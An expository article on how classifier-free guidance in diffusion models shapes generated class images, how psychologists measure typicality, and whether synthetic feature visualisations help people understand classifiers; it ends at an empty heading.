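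Their one-dimensional example has a class with two equal clouds, N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), while inputs in general follow N(0, 1). At γ = 3, the magnified clouds are centred at −9 and 9 with variance 3. On the positive side, the formula gives a median sample of 8.1, with the middle 68% between 6.7 and 9.4. The median is below 9 because W pulls the samples inwards, towards the zero-noise sample at 0. At γ = 10, the magnified centre is at 30 and the median sample is at 27.

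These distances are far greater than for the bell curves, where the median moved only from 1 to 3.6 at γ = 10, because the unconditional model here is crude. If the unconditional distribution included the class, p(x) would be at least p(c) p(x|c), so p(x|c)/p(x) could never exceed 1/p(c). In this example, the ratio is 45 at x = 3 and about 360,000 at x = 6, and it keeps growing, so no classifier could have such probabilities. Guidance therefore keeps pushing samples outwards in places where a true posterior would have levelled off near 1. How much real guidance magnifies features should then depend on how badly the unconditional network fits the class.

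Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that the samples can collapse only so far towards the zero-noise image. At any γ, W behaves like a bell curve with a standard deviation of at least 1, measured in units of the clouds' own spread. They conclude that guidance reduces variety without eliminating it. This result holds for the two equal clouds, which keep half the samples each.

Despite this limit, strong guidance can nearly eliminate a less common kind of image. Suppose the cloud at 3 contains 60% of the class and the one at −3 contains 40%. The zero-noise sample then falls in the larger cloud. By the same formula, the larger cloud's share rises to 67% at γ = 3 and 81% at γ = 12, and approaches 100% as γ grows. The width of W has a lower limit, but the clouds move apart in proportion to γ, so the smaller cloud eventually lies where W is almost zero.

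Their tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the newer text-to-image model FLUX.2-klein and two class-conditional ImageNet models they trained. For each class or prompt, they generated 10,000 images at each guidance strength from the same starting noises and grouped those made at γ = 1 into clusters. As γ increased, the images in a cluster moved further from the unconditional average along the cluster's own direction, but not along random directions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they defined the cluster's direction by where its average image was at γ = 12, so movement in that direction was nearly certain if guidance moved the cluster at all. A more specific prediction also held. At high γ, the images within a cluster had a longer tail on the inner side, as in the one-dimensional example.

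To test the collapse, they looked for prompts that give two kinds of picture about equally often, such as an animal facing left or right. They generated 512 images per prompt at each guidance strength and had a vision-language model label them. A starting noise of exactly zero gave badly flawed images, so they removed only the broad patterns from the noise. In the five prompts they highlight, the kind of picture that this reduced noise produced became more common as γ rose to 12, but the other kind didn't disappear. These five prompts had the largest increase, so the usual effect is smaller.

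It is still uncertain how much of the low-dimensional theory applies to images. Their formula requires the clouds and the unconditional distribution to have the same covariance, which they admit is unrealistic. They also describe an analysis by Pavasovic and co-authors (2025) of a two-cluster mixture, in which the overshoot and the loss of variance disappear as the number of dimensions grows.

### Higher confidence on average, but not for every sample

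*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that, from any given starting noise, guided sampling gives a lower average of 1/p(c|x), the reciprocal of the classifier's confidence, than unguided sampling. The theorem requires exact scores, very small steps and a random sampler. It holds for almost any distribution of data, so it can't specify where the samples end up.

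Without guidance, this average is simply 1/p(c). For the two equally common species, random A's are striped, spotted or crested in proportions of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the average is

0.60/0.75 + 0.39/0.328 + 0.01/0.99 = 2

The spotted animals contribute more than half of the total, although they are a minority, because the classifier gives them low confidence.

This average is most sensitive to the samples with the lowest confidence. If one image's confidence rises from 0.01 to 0.02, its reciprocal falls by 50, while if another's drops from 0.9 to 0.5, its reciprocal rises by less than 1. The theorem can therefore hold even if many images lose confidence, as long as guidance raises the confidence of those where it was very low.

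Jiao and colleagues checked whether this happens in two tests. In the first, the target class was an equal mixture of N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), and the other class was N(0, 1). They ran the sampler 10,000 times at each strength with and without guidance, starting both runs from the same noise. In the second, they generated 20 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured confidence with Inception-V3. In both tests, the average reciprocal of the confidence fell as γ increased, but at every strength some samples had lower confidence with guidance than without it.

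Wu and co-authors proved in 2024 that guidance raises the confidence of every sample for certain Gaussian mixtures. The newer tests show that this isn't true in general, so someone who wants one clear picture of a class should generate several guided images and check each one.

### Does guidance work by removing the model's mistakes?

None of these theorems explains why guided images look better. With exact scores, every unguided sample is already a member of the class, so guidance can only change which members appear. Yet guidance greatly improved the FID of many real models.

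Karras and co-authors offered a different explanation in 2024. A network with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and produces some garbled samples, because the training loss penalises it heavily for missing real images and less for covering unrealistic ones between them. The unconditional prediction spreads its probability even more widely, because describing all images is harder than describing one class. Guidance extrapolates from the unconditional prediction past the conditional one, which moves samples away from the places where both models put too much probability.

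Suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1), a good model has learned N(0, 1.2), and a weak model has learned N(0, 1.6). For the deterministic sampler, the formula behind the Gaussian table gives a final variance of

1.2 × (1.2/1.6)^(γ−1)

At γ = 1.63 this equals 1, so guidance corrects the good model's error exactly. At γ = 3 it is 0.68, so guidance has started to remove genuine variety. If the weak model's variance were too small instead, say 0.9, guidance would make the good model's error worse. The method depends on the weak model making the same kind of mistake as the good one, but to a greater degree.

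Guidance with a weak model that also receives the label can help distinguish the two explanations. The difference between the two models' predictions then contains much less information about the class and mainly reflects the quality of the models. The weak model should therefore be a poor choice if guidance helps by adding evidence for the class, but a better one if guidance helps by removing errors. Karras and co-authors tested this by guiding a model with a smaller, less-trained version of itself, which they call autoguidance. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, autoguidance reached an FID of 1.25, compared with a previous record of 1.81 for ordinary guidance on the same family of models.

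This is strong evidence that correcting errors accounts for much of the improvement in FID. Error correction would also explain why guidance helps less as models improve, since better models have fewer errors to correct. Pfrommer and colleagues likewise suggest that better unconditional models may reduce the benefit of guidance, because the magnification in their theory depends on a poor unconditional model.

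Ordinary guidance does more than remove errors. At high γ, precision and the Inception score keep rising after FID has started to get worse. The samples are then moving away from the real distribution and towards images that a classifier recognises more easily. The theories with exact scores predict this shift, including the loss of variety. At moderate γ, guidance probably has both effects, and a single FID value can't separate them.

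### Guiding only at some noise levels

In the bell-curve example, guidance distorts the samples mostly while the noise is still large. At γ = 3, a sample that would have landed at 1.0 without guidance lands at 1.96. About half of this shift happens while the standard deviation of the noise is above 3.7, nearly four times the spread of the class. The classifier's confidence is then low for every input, so guidance pushes all of them away from B, including those that would have become clear examples of A without it. Only 3% of the shift happens after the noise has dropped below 0.75.

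If we leave guidance off until the noise has dropped to 1.7, the median sample is 1.4 and the middle 68% lie between 0.8 and 2.1. This is close to the tilted distribution, which has a median of 1.4 and a middle 68% between 0.6 and 2.2.

Kynkäänniemi and co-authors (2024) found a similar pattern in image models. Guidance was harmful at high noise levels, useful at intermediate ones and mostly unnecessary at low ones. Restricting it to an intermediate range improved the best FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels from 1.81 to 1.40. This restriction also saves computation, because the sampler needs only one prediction per step outside that range. Autoguidance achieved a better FID of 1.25, but it requires a suitable weak model.

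A schedule generalises this by giving each noise level its own γ. Jiang and Ma (2026) write the final density as a correction that accumulates along the deterministic sampler's path, so one can calculate how changing γ at one noise level affects the result. Jin, Shi and Gu (2026) analyse how the effect of guidance builds up by studying the stages of sampling separately. Galashov and co-authors (2025) instead train a model to choose γ from the noise level and the condition.

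The timing of guidance also determines which kind of variety is lost. In the example with clouds of 60% and 40%, the cloud a sample ends up in is determined while the sample is still very noisy, so early guidance shifts samples towards the larger cloud. If guidance starts only after the clouds have separated, the shares stay at 60% and 40%, and guidance changes only the distribution within each cloud. For a representative set of goldfish pictures, late guidance would therefore preserve the proportion of bowls and ponds better than early guidance.

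A schedule that reproduces the tilted distribution exactly wouldn't necessarily give the best images. If a model's scores are wrong, some of the guidance that seems excessive may be correcting its errors. People therefore have to test a schedule on the model they want to use.

### Oversaturated colours

Strong guidance also tends to produce garish colours. At each step, the sampler can turn the network's prediction into an estimate of the clean image. Guidance replaces the class-conditional estimate x̂_c with

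x̂_c + (γ − 1)(x̂_c − x̂_u)

where x̂_u is the estimate without the label. If the two estimates differ, a large γ can make the result much longer as a vector than either of them. Jin and colleagues measured this in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which works on a compressed encoding of the image. As γ increased, the average length of the encoded images grew and the decoded pictures became more saturated.

To fix this, they rotate the estimate instead of extrapolating it. They measure the angle between x̂_u and x̂_c, multiply it by γ − 1, cap the result at 60 degrees, and rotate x̂_c further away from x̂_u by that amount. They prove that the new estimate is at most √2 times as long as x̂_c.

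For example, let x̂_u be (3, 0) and x̂_c be (3, 1), which has length 3.2. At γ = 5, ordinary guidance gives (3, 5), of length 5.8, while their formula gives about (1.5, 3.2), of length 3.6. Their formula changes the direction slightly more than ordinary guidance does but barely increases the length. On captions from COCO, a collection of photographs with descriptions, they report more natural colours and a better match to the text than with ordinary guidance.

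Rotation limits only the length of the estimate. It still turns every sample away from the unconditional estimate, so it does not restore the kinds of image that strong guidance has made rare, and a picture with natural colours can still be an exaggerated example of its class.

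## Which measure agrees with what people call typical?

Psychologists have measured typicality for about fifty years, mostly by asking people how well something fits their idea of a category. They have compared the answers with quantities very close to the likelihood and the posterior.

### Common features and distinguishing features

Psychologists often apply the two probabilities to single features. Cue validity is p(category|feature), the share of things with the feature that belong to the category. Category validity is p(feature|category), the share of the category's members that have the feature. For species A in the first example, a crest has a cue validity of 0.99 and a category validity of 0.01, while stripes have 0.75 and 0.60.

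Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that both matter: the most typical members of a category share many attributes with other members and few with members of other categories. To test the first half, they took 20 members of each of six categories, such as furniture and fruit, and asked 400 students to list the attributes of some of them. An attribute earned one point for each member of the category that had it, and an item's score was the total for its attributes. For example, an attribute shared by 16 of the 20 fruits added 16 points, 20 times its category validity of 16/20. The scores correlated highly with typicality ratings from earlier participants.

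This score does not depend on other categories. "You eat it" adds the full 20 points to every fruit, although it is just as true of bread. Rosch and Mervis therefore tested the second half separately, and found lower typicality for items that people also placed in other categories or that shared attributes with contrasting categories. They then made up categories of letter strings to control the overlap. Both halves were related to how easily people learned an item, how fast they identified it afterwards and how typical they rated it.

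The two halves are hard to separate in natural categories. Rosch and Mervis expected them to coincide because people tend to form categories that are easy to tell apart. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) make a similar argument about the level at which people make their most basic distinctions ("chair", not "furniture"). They say the cue validity of the category as a whole is highest at that level.

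The family resemblance score isn't a likelihood either, since every attribute adds to it, even a rare one. Suppose two members in 20 have some attribute, independently of their other attributes. Having it makes an item nine times less likely than lacking it, but still adds two points to the item's score. An item with every common attribute scores very well even if no such item exists, like the animal with the common version of all 100 traits. How often people meet the object itself matters less. *Nature of Categories*, a chapter in an open textbook, describes seeing rugs and tables every day but considering one of them much more typical as furniture.

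### When the best example is an ideal

For some categories, an average member is a poor example. For example, the perfect diet food has zero calories, though hardly any diet food does. Psychologists call such a feature an ideal. In 1985, Barsalou found that closeness to ideals predicted typicality in categories built around a goal, but closeness to the category's average did not. In ordinary categories such as birds, both predicted it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories*, ideals matter because they serve the goal, even when few or no members have them.

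Maximising confidence can find an ideal of this kind. If diet foods have fewer calories than other foods, confidence that a food belongs on a diet may keep rising as calories fall, much as it rose without limit for the two bell curves. Here the search stops at a sensible answer because calories can't be negative. But ideals don't always have to distinguish a category from other categories. People prefer a spotless banana to one with a few brown spots, even though both are equally obviously bananas.

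### A formula for representativeness

Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, define a good example as one that provides strong evidence for its class. In the notation used so far, their measure is

R(x, c) = log [ p(x|c) / p(x|not c) ]

where p(x|not c) is the average likelihood under the other classes, weighted by their priors:

p(x|not c) = Σ_{k≠c} p(x|k) p(k) / (1 − p(c))

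Bayes' rule connects this to the posterior:

log [ p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x)) ] = log [ p(c) / (1 − p(c)) ] + R(x, c)

With the class and the priors fixed, the first term on the right is constant, so representativeness ranks inputs in the same order as a perfect classifier's confidence. For species A, representativeness is 4.6 for a crest, 1.1 for stripes and −0.7 for spots.

Some human judgements favour the posterior over the likelihood. Tenenbaum and Griffiths borrow an example from Tversky and Kahneman, in which "being divorced four times" is more representative of Hollywood actresses than "voting Democratic", although it is less common among them.

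In Tenenbaum and Griffiths's main example, people judge the sequence HHTHT to be more representative of a fair coin than HHHHH. A fair coin produces each with the same probability, 1/32, so likelihood can't explain the preference. The example also includes two alternatives, a two-headed coin and a coin that lands heads three times in five, and the three coins have priors of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Sequence | Likelihood, fair | Likelihood, two-headed | Likelihood, 3/5 heads | R for the fair coin | Posterior of the fair coin |
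|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHH | 0.031 | 1 | 0.078 | −2.85 | 0.34 |
| HHTHT | 0.031 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.59 | 0.94 |

For HHTHT, the average likelihood under the two alternatives is 0.0173, and log(0.03125/0.0173) is 0.59.

The result depends on which alternatives people have in mind. If the only alternative were a coin that lands tails 60% of the time, R would be 1.12 for HHHHH and 0.30 for HHTHT, so five heads in a row would be the better example of a fair coin.

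In an experiment, 278 students rated how well four sequences of eight coin flips represented each of four processes: a fair coin, one that always alternates, one that mostly lands heads and one that always lands heads. The ratio correlated with the ratings at 0.94, a similarity measure at 0.92 and the likelihood at 0.87. The ratio's lead over the similarity measure is slight given only 16 average ratings, although the similarity measure had two more parameters to fit.

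### Good examples don't make a good set

A set of examples can also be representative, and here likelihood does much worse. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed 138 students thirty drawings of factory "widgets" that varied only in size, then three samples of three widgets. Each sample had one widget of average size, one larger and one smaller by the same amount. The last two columns give each sample's log likelihood relative to that of three average widgets, and its representativeness under their formula for Gaussian samples, leaving out a term that is the same for all three samples.

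| Distance of the outer widgets, in standard deviations | Mean rating (1–10) | Relative log likelihood | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.2 | −0.003 | −15.9 |
| 1 | 7.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2.85 | 6.9 | −8.1 | −7.9 |

The formula is

R = N log S − [N(m − μ)² + S] / σ²

where N is the number of examples, m their mean, S the sum of their squared distances from m, and μ and σ² the population's mean and variance. It is highest when the sample has the same mean and variance as the population. It puts the three samples in the same order as the students did, while likelihood puts the nearly identical widgets first. The students preferred the middle sample to the widest by only 0.2 points, though, which wasn't a significant difference.

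The same happened with birds. People rated robins as the most representative individual birds, but another 135 students gave a set of three robins the lowest rating, 5.1. A set with a robin, an eagle and a seagull got 6.3, and one with a robin, an ostrich and a penguin got 5.3. A page of images that illustrates a class should therefore not repeat the best one. Strong guidance causes this problem because it makes the samples less varied.

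(Tenenbaum and Griffiths also tried 45 arguments of the form "horses, cows and rhinos have some property, so all mammals do", using the strength of the argument as a proxy for how representative the three animals are. The ratio correlated with people's judgements at 0.80 and the likelihood at −0.31. A different similarity measure did as well as the ratio, with 0.88.)

### Photographs with a label

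In 2011, Abbott, Heller and colleagues tested the ratio on photographs in *Testing a Bayesian Measure of Representativeness Using a Large Image Database*. They used 50 labelled sets, such as "coast", averaging 264 images each, and described the colour and texture of each image with 240 yes-or-no features. They scored each photograph by comparing its probability given the rest of its set with its probability given the whole collection. This score is approximately log p(x|c) − log p(x).

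They compared this ratio with the likelihood alone and with two similarity measures. The prototype measure counts the features on which a photograph differs from the most common values in its set. The exemplar measure adds up the photograph's similarities to every other image in the set. Then 500 people rated 1,809 images on a scale from 1 to 7 for how good an example of its label each one was. The images were those that the ratio, the likelihood or the prototype measure had ranked among the ten best or ten worst of their set.

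| Measure | Mean rating of its top 10 | Mean rating of its bottom 10 | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 5.23 | 3.96 | 0.352 |
| Likelihood | 4.89 | 4.17 | 0.220 |
| Exemplar | not tested | not tested | 0.212 |
| Prototype | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.160 |

The features help explain why likelihood did worse. Suppose 30% of coast photographs have a particular shade of blue, compared with 5% of all photographs. Having the blue lowers a photograph's log likelihood by 0.85, because most coast photographs lack it, but raises the log ratio by 2.10, because the blue is much rarer among photographs in general. Most of the 240 features are absent from most images, so likelihood gives higher scores to photographs with few features, much as pixel densities do to plain images.

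The ratio's lead was statistically reliable, but a correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Some labels in the collection were also clearly wrong, so part of the task was to notice pictures that belonged to another set, which suits a ratio.

### Network outputs against human ratings

In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) asked whether an ordinary classifier's outputs agree with people's typicality ratings. They collected 16 new photographs for each of eight ImageNet classes, including bananas, pillows and teapots, and had 30 people rate how well each picture fitted their idea of the class. They then ranked the pictures by raw class score and by softmax probability. The table gives each ranking's correlation with the human ratings, averaged over the classes.

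| Network | Raw class score | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| OverFeat | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| AlexNet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Two random halves of the human raters agreed at 0.92, and a classifier built on simpler image features reached only 0.28. So the networks had learned a good deal about what people call typical without being trained to. But the results varied greatly by class. With softmax, OverFeat reached 0.82 for bananas, while GoogLeNet reached only 0.07 for teapots.

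We can't tell from the near tie between the two outputs whether people judge by likelihood or by a ratio. We could tell only if the raw score behaved like a log likelihood, and ordinary training gives us no reason to expect that. Lake and colleagues make much the same point, warning that discriminative training may have made the raw scores reflect contrast with other classes too.

People and OverFeat disagreed about some images. People preferred spotless yellow bananas, but OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly. People considered bed pillows more typical than couch pillows, while OverFeat ranked them the opposite way, perhaps because its training set had few bed pillows. It also gave a low score to a red bathtub, which it mistook for a dining table.

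Saleh and colleagues found that this kind of confusion is common for atypical objects. AlexNet's top prediction was wrong for 50% of new typical-looking photographs and 75% of atypical ones, although people could categorise the atypical ones correctly. Confidence in the correct class is therefore a somewhat useful measure of typicality among real photographs.

A newer test compares likelihood more directly with discriminative scores. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, used data in which people saw five images of one category and chose the most and the least typical. They took image features from five vision transformers and scored the images in three ways:

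- the log likelihood under a round Gaussian centred on the category's average, which is a prototype model
- the log likelihood under a sum of small bumps centred on known members, which is an exemplar model
- the logit of a linear classifier

The best combination, the prototype model with features from an ImageNet classifier, predicted both choices 15.3% of the time. Guessing would give 5%, and predicting one person's choices from everyone else's gave 32.75%. No combination was significantly better than all the others. The linear classifiers were much better at classification but not at predicting people's choices. Similarly, GoogLeNet was the best recogniser in the earlier test but was not clearly better on typicality.

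Inbar and Golan's simulations showed that the 15 combinations make different predictions, so a larger set of human judgements might separate them. The newest of their five networks, DINOv2, dates from 2023, and it remains to be seen whether the large vision models of 2025 and 2026 come closer to people. (Language models can be tested too. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) recounts an early attempt with word2vec, which represents words as vectors, where the average correlation over 16 categories was only 0.29.)

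### Caricatures

A caricature exaggerates whatever distinguishes a face. If people recognise faces by what sets them apart, a caricature might work better than an accurate drawing. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, tested this with a program that describes a face by 169 points and moves each point according to

drawing = face + e × (face − average face)

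The drawing is accurate when e = 0, a 50% caricature when e = 0.5, and an "anticaricature", halfway to the average, when e = −0.5. Chen and colleagues' stereotype has the same form, but moves away from the average of a rival class.

Twenty graduate students tried to name people in their department from drawings. Correct answers took 3.2 seconds for a 50% caricature, 6.4 seconds for an accurate drawing and 12.3 seconds for an anticaricature. The caricature and the anticaricature are equally far from the real face, so a measure that depended only on closeness to that face would predict equal times. A ratio also depends on the distance to other people's faces, which is greater for the caricature.

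The advantage was only in speed. People correctly named 33% of the caricatures, 38% of the accurate drawings and 27% of the anticaricatures, and these differences weren't significant. The drawings were bare outlines, and people failed to name most of them.

When the same people chose the drawing that was the best likeness, their choices averaged about 16% exaggeration, though the drawings varied in steps of 25%. They rated 25% caricatures and accurate drawings about equally, and both above 25% anticaricatures. Rhodes and colleagues suggest that realism limits the exaggeration people prefer, since a strong caricature can push the lower lip above the upper one. If so, people balance distinctiveness against plausibility, as feature visualisation does with its realism term.

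Familiarity also mattered. Twenty students who didn't know the faces compared the drawings with photographs. They gave the accurate drawings 4.12 out of 7 on average, the 25% anticaricatures 3.75 and the 25% caricatures 3.29. Unlike recognising a colleague, matching a drawing to a photograph requires no knowledge of how the face differs from others.

### Typicality from a diffusion model

Abbott and colleagues needed hand-made features to compute their ratio. Siglidis and colleagues get an approximate ratio from a diffusion model, by measuring how much the label helps it to remove noise:

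T(x|c) = average of [ L_t(x, no label) − L_t(x, c) ]

Here L_t is the squared error of the predicted noise at noise level t, and the average is over noise levels and random noise.

This resembles a log-likelihood ratio because, for a model with perfect predictions, −log p(x) equals a constant plus the expected error added up over all noise levels, with a known weight w_t for each. The same holds for −log p(x|c) and the error with the label, with the same constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant:

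log p(x|c) − log p(x) = Σ_t w_t [ L_t(x, no label) − L_t(x, c) ]

T uses equal weights instead of the correct ones. Siglidis and colleagues also left out the lowest and highest noise levels because this improved their results. T is therefore useful for ranking but isn't a calibrated ratio. The errors in the two predictions may not cancel either.

Suppose the denoising error on a patch of plain background is 0.10 with or without the label "1920s", while the label lowers the error on a pair of goggles from 0.30 to 0.26. The background's lower error suggests a higher likelihood, but its typicality is zero because the label doesn't change the error. The goggles have a typicality of 0.04.

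To summarise a collection, Siglidis and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on it, kept the 1,000 patches with the highest average T for each label and grouped them into 32 clusters. The car clusters included running boards for the 1920s and large grilles on the sides of the engine for the 1930s. The portrait clusters included military caps for the 1940s and, for several decades, glasses in the style of the period. The street-view clusters included post boxes and sash windows for the United States, electricity warning signs for Japan and bollards for Thailand.

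The method also selected flaws from poor printing or scanning in old photographs and processing errors in street views. These are correct answers by the formula, because such flaws can be excellent evidence of a decade or a country. Websites for GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street view comes from, recommend some of the street-view errors as clues. Most people asked for something typical of the 1920s would ignore scanning flaws, but the label applies to the whole image file, and neither a ratio nor a likelihood separates the person in the photograph from flaws in the scan.

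The results for cars, faces and streets show patches without human typicality ratings, so they don't measure agreement with people. But for chest X-rays, Siglidis and colleagues compared T with regions that experts had marked as diseased. Fine-tuning raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 3.2% to 9.6%, where 100% would be a perfect match.

### Which tasks favour likelihood, and which a ratio

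People's answers agree best with a ratio when the task involves deciding between possible sources. This was true for the coin sequences, for photographs with a label that might be wrong and, judging by how quickly people named them, for familiar faces.

Other tasks leave out the alternative classes. To find average faces for their caricatures, Rhodes and colleagues asked 40 students whether each face looked like most other faces or was unusual, which depends on how common the face's features are, and so on likelihood. Comparing a drawing with a photograph also favours closeness over distinctiveness. In Inbar and Golan's data, the five images usually all clearly belonged to the category, so rival categories barely affected the choice, and a prototype likelihood did slightly better. People want a set of examples to have roughly the spread of the whole class, which neither measure gives if we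 apply it to one item at a time.

The evidence for a ratio doesn't cover images that an optimiser finds by maximising a classifier's confidence. Abbott and colleagues and Lake and colleagues used real photographs, and the caricatures were made from real faces. A ratio also depends on which alternatives are considered, as the coin sequences showed. A softmax compares "baseball" only with the other classes on its list, whereas a person can also consider that the image is just a pattern.

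As a made-up example, suppose a fooling image has a likelihood of e^(−1000) as a baseball, an average likelihood of e^(−1010) under the other listed classes, and a likelihood of e^(−900) as a computer-made pattern. If the other listed classes are the only alternatives, the image's representativeness as a baseball is 10, which is very high. If patterns get even a thousandth of the weight among the alternatives, its representativeness falls to about −93. Nguyen and colleagues added this missing alternative when they retrained AlexNet with an extra class for fooling images, which made it much harder to fool.

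## Do generated class images help people understand a classifier?

A picture of a class can show people what its members look like or what the classifier responds to. For species A, a striped animal shows what members usually look like, and a crested one shows what raises the classifier's confidence most. The fooling image for "baseball" was a poor picture of a baseball, but its red stitching was a good hint about what AlexNet responded to.

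If people can name the class from a generated image, the image shows what the class looks like. Testing whether it also helps them understand the classifier requires a different task, in which they predict something they haven't been told, such as which of two new photographs will get the stronger response from the classifier.

### Pictures that people can name

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge images from VITAL, which matches the features of real photographs, and from competing methods. In the first task, people saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well an image reflected it. In the second, they rated how closely an image generated for a unit inside the network matched the photograph crops that most activate that unit. In the third, they described an image without any hint, and a text encoder measured how close each description was to the class name.

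VITAL got about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two tasks. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. 95% of its images reached a similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

This is good evidence that people recognise what VITAL's images show. But an ordinary photograph of a goldfish would probably have done at least as well on the first and third tasks, even though it contains no information about the network.

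### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, directly tested how well people could predict what activates a channel inside GoogLeNet. In each trial, participants saw reference images that activate one channel strongly and, in most trials, others that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The references were either synthetic images made with Olah and co-authors' method or ImageNet photographs, which the experimenters included as a simple baseline.

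| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthetic references | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | 9 strong and 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | 9 strong and 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | 1 strong | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic images helped people do better than they did without any references, when they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs helped more, and people were also more confident with them and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than laypeople, and people did only slightly better on units hand-picked for their especially clear visualisations than on random ones.

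Photographs had an advantage in this test because the new photographs, like the reference photographs, came from the two extremes of the channel's range, so people could match them by general resemblance. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to predict responses to natural images. That is fair if the classifier will only process ordinary photographs, but the test can't show whether synthetic images reveal responses to strange inputs.

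People can also get the right answer by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated a later version of the task with two networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These give almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. People had apparently used the weakly activating images to work out what the unit did not respond to.

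Measured against these new baselines, ViT-B/32 looks easier to understand than ResNet-50, because it scores about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its own. The raw scores from an earlier study, 80% for ViT-B/32 and 83% for ResNet-50, had suggested the opposite. Elimination is less of a problem when comparing kinds of reference image within one network. Photographs also beat synthetic images when people saw a single strong image and no weak ones.

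### Predicting what happens when part of an image is hidden

Supporters of synthetic images also argue that an optimised image might isolate the feature that activates a unit. Photographs of dogs usually show eyes, noses and fur together, so a viewer can't tell which of these activates it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument with a different task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

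The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel patch hiding a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other lowered it as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

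Each of five groups of 50 crowdworkers saw a different kind of reference image. One group saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, which should have made the cause easy to see.

| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. That group still beat chance, probably because some parts of a photograph are obviously more important than others. Always picking the copy that hides the least of the main object gets 63%, as does always picking the copy whose patch covers the least varied area. People shown synthetic images scored seven points higher than those without references and four points higher than either rule, but the images showed no advantage in identifying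 causes.

Low effort is an unlikely explanation, since two of the experimenters took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers. The task may have been too crude, because a square patch of fixed size often hides more or less than the feature that matters. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects.

Both experiments used units inside one network from 2014 and one visualisation method from 2017. Neither tested class outputs, or images from a generator or a diffusion model. More realistic images might be easier to use, but the success of ordinary photographs suggests that generated images would have to improve a great deal to be more helpful than photographs.

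### Newer networks and a better test

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two open-ended tasks, so that people could not answer by ruling out the wrong image. People first saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and heatmaps marking where the feature occurs in those photographs. In one task, they then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought the feature occurred. In the other, they described the feature in their own words.

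The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. The experimenters chose the sparse autoencoder features that mattered most for predicting ImageNet classes. In the clicking task, chance was 50 and the maximum score was 100. The median score was 86 for an ordinary supervised transformer and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of the same size class, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP. Features that occupy a small part of the image tended to be easier to understand.

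People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 had the lowest score in the clicking task, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least with each other. A picture that seems clear can therefore mislead people, which is a reason not to judge visualisations by ratings alone.

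Everyone saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the study can't separate their contributions. It compares how understandable the networks are when people have a good explanation, rather than how good each part of the explanation is.

### Do generated images follow the same path through the network?

The human studies test whether people learn something useful from an image. Another kind of test checks whether the network processes a generated image the way it processes real images of the class. If it doesn't, the generated image may produce the right class output for reasons that have little to do with how the network classifies real images.

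Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, propose a way to check whether a network processes a generated image like photographs of the same class. At each layer, they rank the network's activations for two images and compute how well the rankings agree. They then scale the result so that 0 is the average agreement between photographs of different classes and 1 is the average between photographs of the same class. A good generated image of a cat should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats, so it should score close to 1.

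In the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, images generated for its class outputs with Olah and co-authors' method scored near 0 for similarity to photographs of the same class. A synthetic cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as it resembled photographs of pizzas. Similarity rose only in the last third, where it had to rise for the image to activate the cat output.

Low agreement in the first layers isn't a serious problem, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and a useful diagram of a cat could have unusual colours. But the middle layers respond to parts of objects, so low agreement there suggests that the network processes the image in an unusual way to produce the cat output. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images don't explain how a network processes natural images. They also stress that passing the check wouldn't prove an image trustworthy.

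### Prototype Generation

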